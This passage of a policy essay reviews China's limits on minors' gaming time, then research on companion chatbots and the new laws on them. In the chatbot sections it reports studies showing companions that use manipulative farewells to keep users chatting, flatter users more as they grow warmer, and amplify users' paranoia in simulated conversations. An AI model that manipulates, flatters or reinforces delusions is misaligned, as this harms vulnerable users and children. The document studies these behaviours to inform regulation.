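Figueiredo (2025) reported that Ukie rejected the study and complained about it to the government. Xiao openly favours stricter regulation, but the researchers had fixed their method in advance and published their data, so Ukie could check the results game by game. The industry also points out, for example in Video Games Europe's *Report by the Belgian Gaming Commission on loot boxes*, that parents already have tools to control spending and playing time on every platform. Like voluntary gambling limits, these tools are optional, so they protect only children whose parents use them.

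### Three hours a week

In November 2019, China began requiring online game companies to stop people under 18 from playing for more than 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and from playing at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021, it reduced this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. The most a child could legally play in an ordinary week fell from 10.5 hours to three. Each company has to establish its players' identities and ages.

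Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, tested the 2019 rule with records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The data cover 7 billion hours of play in China, across 2.4 billion accounts and more than a million games, in the 11 weeks before and after the rule began. The researchers counted an account as playing heavily in any week when it was used for more than four hours a day on six days. They later repeated the comparison for the 2021 rule.

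| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **2019 rule** | | |
| Accounts playing heavily in a week | 0.77% | 0.88% |
| Average weekly play per account | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours |
| **2021 rule** | | |
| Accounts playing heavily in a week | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| Average weekly play per account | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

The increases don't show that the rules backfired, because heavy play rose even more in Russia, Poland, Sweden and Belgium at the end of 2019, and Chinese accounts showed no significant change compared with accounts elsewhere in East Asia. The researchers also followed 10,000 regular players through the 22 weeks around the start of the 2019 rule. Heavy play among them declined steadily, but it did the same in a similar group in 2017, when no new rule began, perhaps because people play a game less the longer they have had it. After allowing for that decline, the researchers found no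 sign that the rule had reduced heavy play.

Zendle and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the policy didn't work. Their data can't show whether it worked for children, because Unity doesn't record players' ages. Tencent, China's largest game company, said that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in Unity's data, and the 2019 rule had stopped all of them from playing heavily, heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%, less than it often varied from week to week. The researchers had decided in advance that the odds of heavy play would have to double to matter in practice. A fall that large would roughly halve heavy play, which a rule affecting so few players could not have done.

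The study also measured play by account rather than by person. It covered far more accounts than China's roughly 1.4 billion inhabitants, so someone who divided five hours a day between two games might not count as a heavy player. The study is good evidence that the limits did not reduce heavy play overall in this part of the market, but weak evidence about their effect on children's play.

Tencent's figure doesn't prove that the policy succeeded. It dates from after the 2019 rule, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. If Tencent relied on registered ages, it would also count a child playing on a parent's account as an adult. The two sources also describe different parts of the industry, since Unity's data come mainly from small developers. Tencent is prominent enough for the government to watch closely and can afford to check ages. A studio with a few employees may be unable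 to check ages or do much else the rule requires, and children shut out of Tencent's games may move to that studio's games.

Borrowing an adult's account is the best-known way around the limits. New accounts did not increase after the 2019 rule, but children may still have borrowed accounts, since using a parent's existing login doesn't create a new one. Children could also use a VPN. To find out how common each method is, researchers would need records that include players' real ages. Chinese companies have not given independent researchers the playing-time data that the companies collect under the rules.

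### New laws for minors

Recent proposals on loot boxes mostly focus on children, so they depend on age checks, as China's limits do. Brazil's 2025 law on children's online safety, ECA Digital, covers social networks and games (Santiago, 2026, *ECA Digital ainda exige mudanças na publicidade para menores*). It also includes rules on loot boxes, which *Entenda as regras de loot boxes no Brasil e o que muda* (Victoria, 2026) compares with those in Europe.

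In October 2026 a preliminary government survey found six well-known games that had loot boxes and did not verify players' ages, including *Call of Duty*, *Genshin Impact* and *Counter-Strike 2* (Correia, 2026, *Governo quer aperto na fiscalização sobre jogos com loot boxes*). The justice ministry asked the national data protection agency to prioritize them (Souza, 2026, *Os jogos na mira do governo por sistema de recompensas*). Starting with a few famous games is more realistic than Belgium's attempt to cover everything at once, because large publishers have more to lose and one case can protect many players. But this approach does little about the thousands of smaller games that a child could play instead.

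In November 2026, the European Commission published a draft Digital Fairness Act that would ban loot boxes for minors across the EU and require clearer information about purchases in games (Tróia, 2026, *UE avança com lei para banir loot boxes a menores*). A company can give up the Belgian market at little cost, but leaving the whole EU would be much more expensive, so regulators would have more leverage over publishers and app stores if the regulators have enough staff to use it.

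## How companion chatbots hold their users, and what is known about harm

China's limits on games restricted playing time. With companion chatbots, what happens during use also matters, because the software can respond when a user tries to leave.

Some features that prolong chatbot use also appear in gambling machines and games. A conversation has no natural end, which Schüll would call bottomlessness. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) finds that limitless topics and the ability to keep several chats going draw people into long sessions. Replies vary unpredictably, and some apps let a user who dislikes one reply generate another, rather like a free spin. Notifications bring people back to the app. De Freitas and colleagues examined six popular apps, of which three showed advertisements and five sold extras. The main trials of chatbots don't isolate the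 effects of notifications, unpredictable replies or paid tiers, so estimates of their importance are mostly guesses based on other products.

Researchers know more about the social features. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) coins the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships to get them to act in the product's interest instead of their own. Software used on-screen characters to nudge people long before generative AI, but a chatbot can tailor its appeal to the conversation and make it at the moment the user wants to leave.

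### Saying goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and in 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share passed 50% in the longest conversations.

The researchers had an AI model, GPT-4o, play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell, 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers judged 59% of the replies to the farewell manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

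The audit doesn't show that companies planned these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover may well object when the user leaves. Of the five apps that produced such replies, Chai had the lowest rate, even though its staff trained a scoring model to favour engaging replies. Flourish's result shows that a companion can let users leave without these replies.

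The researchers then tested how the replies affect users. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would want to stop using the app.

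| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Wish to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Description of physically holding the user back | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 48 |
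| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The researchers' "up to 14×" more engagement refers to messages, which rose from an average of 0.23 to 3.60 after the hint, while the extra time was 82 seconds. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger made people send more messages without staying longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among a sample of those who replied, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it.

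Pleas, pressure and threats made people want to quit the app, but the hint, which held them longest, did not. A company that tracked its cancellations might therefore drop the other tactics and keep the most effective one. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on an established relationship.

A weakness of these experiments is that the participants were paid strangers who said goodbye because the researchers told them to, whereas a real user has decided to leave. An extra minute and a half in one session also doesn't show that such replies add hours over several months.

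De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, suggests that pleas are powerful because they make users feel responsible for the chatbot, so leaving feels like abandoning someone in need. The experiment did not support this idea, since guilt did not explain why people stayed. But few people would feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier, and nobody has run the same test on long-term users.

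### Warmth as a dose

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour much as a drug trial varies a dose. A relationship-seeking chatbot invites a personal bond, for example by claiming feelings and experiences, sharing secrets and showing concern for the user.

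A language model converts text into long lists of numbers as it processes it. The researchers trained another list, a steering vector, that makes the model's replies more relationship-seeking when they add it partway through:

steered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector

λ sets the strength of the steering vector. The chatbot was warmest at 1, behaved as usual at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. An ordinary instruction to be warm can lose its effect when a user asks for a different style, but the steering vector was largely unaffected by such requests.

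In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned one of five strengths, either emotional topics or government policy to discuss, and a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations. The other 1,506 of the study's 3,534 participants had a single session and answered questions a month later. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones over the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

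| Participants' rating | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

The warm versions lost much of their appeal. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week grew in every group, and faster with warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can go on wanting something they like less and less.

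The comparison is suggestive, but the evidence for it is mixed. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but the warm versions as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. A regulator would most like to know whether warmth makes people use a chatbot for more hours, but the trial can't show this because the researchers set the length of the sessions.

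Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell over the month. In 23% of them, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. About a quarter of people would show this pattern even if both trends were pure noise, so the difference between chatbot versions is more informative. The researchers estimate one additional case for every 23 people who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, which implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%. For people who also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, they estimate one additional case for every 11.

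Liking and attachment were both highest at a moderate dose of warmth (λ = 0.5) and lower at λ = 1, apparently because too much warmth put people off. Toning down a very warm chatbot could therefore make people more attached to it, whereas lowering the maximum stake on a gambling machine always lowers the expected loss per spin. By the researchers' estimate, the median AI model released in 2025 had a natural warmth of about 0.28, and newer models have been getting warmer.

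Warmer versions of the model were also more sycophantic, meaning they told users what they wanted to hear. In tests over a slightly wider range, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. It is therefore unclear from the trial whether people became attached to a chatbot that seemed to care about them or to one that agreed with them. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) write that flattery is so common because developers train models on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that support what they already believe. Kirk and colleagues add that ratings from a single conversation overstate how engaging people will find a warm chatbot a month later.

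Persistent memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants noticed it easily, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without it. But it did not make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no effect on mental health. It made the chatbot seem only 3 points more like a friend. Memory may still help commercial apps keep their users, which the trial couldn't test. Someone who leaves an app after two years gives up a companion that knows their history, and this may discourage them from switching even if memory doesn't make conversations more pleasant.

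A month of conversation with a warm chatbot did not improve people's psychosocial health. Compared with the cold versions, the warm versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations and social health by 0.04, and the trial was large enough to rule out anything but small effects. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, however, the emotional group did no worse and the policy group did better. This suggests that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being harmed, but people were not randomly assigned between the studies.

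### Heavy use and loneliness

The trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offers some evidence on heavier use. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time using it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than people who had started at the same level but used it less.

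The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so someone having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more. They did assign the kind of chatbot, either text or one of two voices, and the kind of topic. Their March 2025 paper reported less loneliness and dependence with voice than with text, at least among lighter users. Another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions, so the benefit of voice is doubtful. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly overall, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers can't rule out other causes, such as the season.

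Surveys of people who chose to use chatbots cover longer periods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.ai from September 2024 and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at first tended to keep doing so, and those who did had lower well-being, but the link was tiny. Someone one standard deviation above average in early use ended up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being through continued intensive use.

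Zhang and colleagues think the main reason is that heavy users spend less time with other people. That is plausible, but they measured time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced that time or whether heavy users already spent little time with others. Nearly 63% of the original participants dropped out of the study, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbot, so about a quarter of these fairly committed users managed to quit or lost interest within a year.

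Loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people felt more emotionally isolated, they tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and when they used chatbots more, they tended to feel more isolated later.

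The second half of this loop appeared when the researchers used a single question about emotional isolation, but not when they used a broader and more stable scale of social connection. Hedrih's (2026) *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that "social purposes" also included asking for advice about life decisions, which means many participants were not using a companion in the usual sense. If the result holds up, harm may not be confined to the heaviest users. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that even small increases in use made a difference to loneliness.

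People with few friends may be at greater risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. These people also have the most to gain from company, so it is hard to separate the chatbot's effect from their reasons for using it.

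### Comfort, and a comparison with word games

Companion chatbots relieve loneliness for a while. De Freitas summarizes experiments in which talking to one reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger, mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, the relief returned with each session but did not build up. In another study, exchanging daily texts with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

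*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026), a survey of 467 users, fits that pattern. People with closer bonds to their chatbot were much more likely to say that the relationship met their need for closeness, but their loneliness differed only slightly from that of other users. A companion can evidently satisfy someone during a conversation without changing the rest of their social life. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the person would otherwise have done with that time.

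Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) provides the strongest evidence against general alarm. They randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or the effect they perceived on their relationships. More vulnerable participants did not report larger effects. Chatbot users who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, which they mostly described as good.

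Four weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on, and 65 people in each group answered. Forty had kept playing word games, and 26 of them were still playing when asked. Fourteen had kept talking to Replika, and six were still using it. Both products offered rewards for regular use and advertised subscriptions, so these features alone do not make a chatbot habit-forming.

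The result is evidence against the idea that anyone who tries a companion will get hooked. But Wordle is a strange benchmark for harm because it offers only one short puzzle a day. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion. Most people who try a slot machine don't become regular players either, yet the business depends on the few who do. Only 155 people finished the trial, so it would probably have missed any average effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, and it could provide almost no evidence about a problem that affects one user in a hundred.

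### When a companion disappears

Users' attachment is easiest to see when a company takes the companion away. In a survey that De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology they were asked about, but less than the death of a pet.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a company shut down a companion, restricted access or removed a feature. It compared Reddit posts before and after each change, using an interrupted time series that accounted for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts all increased immediately. The reaction was generally worse when the change disrupted the relationship more, and several kinds of distress were also worse when the company gave users less help with the transition.

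The study is better evidence that the reaction exists than of its size. Apart from shutdowns and complete losses of access, it included only changes that had already provoked documented complaints, so it leaves out those that users took calmly. People who post about a companion on Reddit are also probably more attached than most users. Still, the study indicates that a ban or sudden redesign of a companion can itself hurt the people it is meant to protect. Norway faced less of this problem when it removed its slot machines, because few players thought of the machine as a friend.

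### Rare severe cases

A chatbot can seriously harm a few people even when its average effects are close to zero. If none of the roughly 2,000 participants in Kirk's main trial had suffered a severe crisis because of the chatbot, the true rate could still be as high as one in 670, or 15,000 people among 10 million users. The participants also had short sessions, a button for reporting harm and researchers monitoring them, unlike ordinary users.

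Dohnány and colleagues describe how a crisis might develop. A user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more confident and expresses it more strongly. Since the chatbot adapts to the conversation so far, its next reply goes further too. They simulated 300 such conversations, with one AI model playing a user of varying paranoia and another playing the chatbot, and found that each model's paranoia increased the other's. A simulation without people can show that a chatbot tends to go along with a user's growing delusion, but not how often a real person would develop one this way.

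Two of the researchers also treat patients in British mental health clinics, and report seeing similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis and mania. They expect the risk to be greatest for people whose condition already makes them jump to conclusions or avoid others. For instance, someone with social anxiety may prefer a companion that never rejects them, and so lose the chance to learn that other people usually don't reject them.

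Case reports like these show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Cause can also be unclear, because a person in the early stages of psychosis may talk to a chatbot more because they are already ill. Chatbot companies also face lawsuits over the deaths of young users, but a court can decide only whether a company is responsible in a particular case, not how often such harm occurs. Rare benefits are equally hard to count. In one survey that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide, but nobody can check what would have happened without it.

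The largest gap in the evidence concerns children, because the chatbot trials described here studied adults. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that De Freitas summarizes, 72% had tried an AI companion by 2025, 13% used one daily, and a third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with a companion instead of a person. A four-week experiment on adults is a poor guide to how such use affects someone who is still learning how friendships work.

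## The rules for companion chatbots so far

Lawmakers have written rules for companion chatbots mostly to protect children, although most research on the users has studied adults. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve American states with laws on these products. Three states' laws were in force, and the other nine states' laws were due to take effect in 2027. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, reported that state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. China has had a national rule since July 2026, and the European Union is considering one.

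### Notices and crisis protocols

New York's first law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to AlgeriaTech. It requires companies to remind users that they are talking to a computer, to detect suicidal thoughts and to refer users who have them to crisis services. California enacted a similar law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, according to LegiList's *SB 243* (2025). A company must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and it must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

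SB 243 has further rules for users the company knows are minors. The company must always tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and have safeguards against sexually explicit material.

All twelve state laws require notices and crisis protocols. Washington also requires companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age. Oregon requires companies to draw on clinical expertise when deciding how a chatbot should respond to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting a hotline number. Several states forbid companies to let chatbots pose as mental health professionals.

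Every state except New York and Rhode Island had extra rules for minors by September. These generally require reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and tricks to increase use, such as points or rewards. Colorado's law reportedly singles out rewards at unpredictable intervals, like those of a slot machine. The Oregon and Washington laws, both effective on 1 January 2027, also cover messages in which a chatbot acts abandoned when a minor leaves, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Connecticut goes further and forbids a company to offer minors a companion if the company could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

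Most of these duties apply only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, and a company that never asks users their age may not know. Colorado requires companies to make a commercially reasonable effort to estimate users' ages, and Georgia requires this where the risk of sexual content justifies it.

### Which chatbots count

California's definition covers a system that can meet a user's social needs, for instance by seeming human and keeping up a relationship over many conversations. Most of the state laws use a similar test. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska instead cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". All the laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots for business use or a narrow purpose, such as a video game character that talks only about the game.

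A narrow definition lets a company argue that its product is an assistant, even if some customers confide in it every night. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating AI companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint", because the underlying technology and design features cause the risks. That seems right, because the largest trials of emotional use have tested general-purpose models. But a broad definition also applies rules written for companion products to chatbots with other purposes, such as math tutoring.

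The table compares the four measures that go furthest beyond notices and crisis protocols.

| | Status | Whom it mainly protects | Chatbots covered | Use of earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | All ages, with extra rules for minors | Those offering ongoing emotional interaction | Users can delete their history |
| New York's S9051B | Effective 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | Nearly all general chatbots | No personal or health information from earlier sessions |
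| California's SB 1119 | Mostly effective 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | Those that can meet social needs | Off by default, with looser rules from age 16 |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed 17 September 2026 | Minors | Companions and general chatbots that minors can use | Off by default, except for safety |

### China's rules for all ages

China's Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026. Much of the text covers adults as well as children, according to the article-by-article summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Companies may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. When someone asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not use further conversation to keep them there. On its face, this requirement rules out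 all five manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested, including the hint that there is one more thing to say.

Companies must also display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Just Security describes this as a rule for every user, while Latham & Watkins lists it among the duties towards people who show signs of dependence. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial would rarely have used ChatGPT long enough to see the reminder.

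The rules for minors are much stricter. Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service. Minors may use only a special mode with time limits and reminders that the chatbot isn't real. Parents can see summaries of use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

A company must submit a safety assessment before launching a companion service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the company has done this before they list its app, so China has settled a version of the question that the Belgian case against Apple left open. The largest fine is only 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, but the authorities can also order a company to stop the service. Just Security points out that emotional dependence, the harm that most distinguishes these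 rules, isn't a separate category in the assessment.

The Measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, as long as the service doesn't involve ongoing emotional interaction. But users decide what to talk about, and according to an article in Just Security, they can come to treat a study bot as a friend.

China's biggest companies responded to this uncertainty by removing the part of their products that the rules most obviously covered. On the day the rules took effect, Doubao and Qwen, general assistants with about 345 million and 166 million monthly users, shut down the characters that users had created. Tencent's Yuanbao had done the same on 30 June. Users had ten days' notice. Some had built a character to speak like a dead relative or partner, and others were losing a character they had talked to daily for two years and regarded as a lover.

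ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed those users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. Under Maoxiang's privacy policy from the day the rules took effect, the app "may" require age verification. Its minor mode has only four characters, all tutors, but a child can avoid it by registering with an adult's phone or identity number, as with China's limits on games. Smaller companion apps kept running. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many Doubao and Qwen users moved to them or stopped using companions.

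### New York's twelve prohibited features

New York's second law regulates the chatbot's manner. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. Under the text of New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a chatbot that talks to someone under 18 may not:

- suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
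- give personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- ask about the user's emotions, or discuss them, beyond answering what the user wrote
- use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings

The other five prohibitions cover sexual content, encouraging suicide or other self-destructive behaviour, encouraging secrecy or isolation, putting engagement ahead of safety, and any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation. The list is close to a legal description of what Kirk and colleagues called relationship-seeking behaviour. It contains no limits on time, notifications or rewards.

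Read literally, the law prohibits many things that few parents would worry about. A chatbot could not play Sherlock Holmes for a 15-year-old, because Holmes is a fictional human, and a chatbot that introduced itself as a maths tutor might be implying a professional relationship. If a teenager asked which of two films was better, the chatbot could compare reviews but not state a preference. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law doesn't define flattery, so the answer will depend on the attorney general and the courts.

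New York's memory rule also has no exception for safety, unlike the Californian law and the European proposal. If a girl told a chatbot on Monday that she wanted to die, the chatbot could not use that information on Tuesday, even to treat an ambiguous message with more care. The crisis protocol from New York's 2025 law would still apply to whatever she wrote on Tuesday.

The law leaves little room to argue about which chatbots it covers. It applies to any generative AI system that people talk or write to and that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses". An assistant for research or technical help is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics, so ChatGPT and its rivals aren't exempt.

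A company must apply the prohibitions to every user it hasn't established to be an adult, so it can't defend itself by saying it didn't know a user's age. It also can't accept a user's own word for being 18. It must offer more than one way of checking age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, notes that every user will get the child's version until proven an adult. The law will also change chatbots for adults who would rather not prove their age.

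Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The text doesn't specify whether each flattering reply counts as a separate violation. If it does, the penalties for a popular chatbot could become enormous within hours.

### California's default limits and audits

In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on companion chatbots because he feared it would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for young people. In his veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he promised a new bill the following year. He signed the resulting bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026) explains that it is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide.

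The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, sets default limits on how minors can use a companion chatbot:

- one hour in a single session
- two hours a day across all of the company's companion chatbots
- no push notifications
- no persistent memory

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so the limits stay in place if no parent has linked one. This makes them much harder to ignore than the voluntary limits in Victoria's YourPlay scheme. But the Californian limit, like Belgium's weekly limit on gambling deposits, applies separately to each company, so a teenager who uses three companies' chatbots can spend six hours a day with them.

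The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. A company may store their old conversations for them to reopen, as long as it doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. It may also offer fuller memory if it has controls that keep the chatbot from returning to risky topics or otherwise stop its safeguards from weakening over time.

SB 1119 also lists fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour that companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. Several overlap with New York's list, but California's wording is more lenient. It covers only praise that is excessive for the context, while New York bans flattery outright. A company whose chatbot occasionally misbehaves despite good safeguards also has a defence in California that New York's text doesn't offer. Some of the behaviours on California's list concern keeping users in the app, such as discouraging a child from taking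 a break, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

Eichen and Leong (2026) stress in *Adam's Law* that companies must determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. Companies get the age from the phone's operating system or app store, which should cost a small company less than running its own checks. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects to the trend towards age verification, which Ambrose considers one of the ineffective ideas that lawmakers have copied from social media rules. Ambrose prefers better parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

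Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The law ties these assessments to releases, although the governor's office called them annual, according to TechSpot. Independent auditors must check compliance by 2029, or before launch if the product comes out later, and every two years after that. The public will see only a high-level summary, and the attorney general can request the full report only for cause.

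Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032. That probably exempts every specialist companion company, since even Character.ai was earning far less before its bankruptcy. The early audits will therefore apply to companies like OpenAI and Google, if their assistants count as companions. The smaller companies still have to follow the other rules. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue for serious harm.

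The new law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. It sets no date for the deletion, and Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January. The usage limits and new reminders don't begin until 1 July 2027. Unless the legislature fixes this, California seems to be heading for six months without the old protections for minors or most of their replacements.

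### Closing the chat to minors

Most of SB 1119 applies only to companies that let children use their companions. A company that bars children must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it is exempt from the limits, risk assessments and audits.

Character.ai had already done this. In October 2025, while facing lawsuits from families, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day, and it planned to lower that limit over the following weeks. Minors could still use other parts of the site, such as tools for making videos and stories. No state law then in force required these changes.

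Some of those teenagers may then have given a false age, moved to another companion or begun confiding in a general assistant, and some may have spent the time with friends. The company doesn't appear to have published anything that would show how many did each. The study of Reddit posts after companions changed or disappeared suggests that some were distressed, but it did not follow people to their next app.

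OpenAI still lets minors use ChatGPT, but with restrictions. If its systems estimate that a user is probably under 18, they may switch the account to a mode with less access to sexual or romantic role-play and to depictions of self-harm. If a teenager is in acute distress, the company may notify a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. OpenAI can restrict companionship without excluding teenagers because they mostly want ChatGPT for other things, whereas open-ended chat with a character was Character.ai's main product.

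### Europe's test of emotional dependence

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Its Article 14 would forbid features and behaviours that simulate a relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). Article 14 covers both AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. The two definitions overlap, but both carry the same duties, so a company would gain little by arguing about which one fits its product. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

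New York's law names the forbidden behaviour, while the European test depends on the behaviour's effect. The European test is therefore harder to evade by inventing a new trick, but also harder to apply. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. Each message could be harmless on its own, but weeks of them might lead the child to rely on the chatbot instead of on people.

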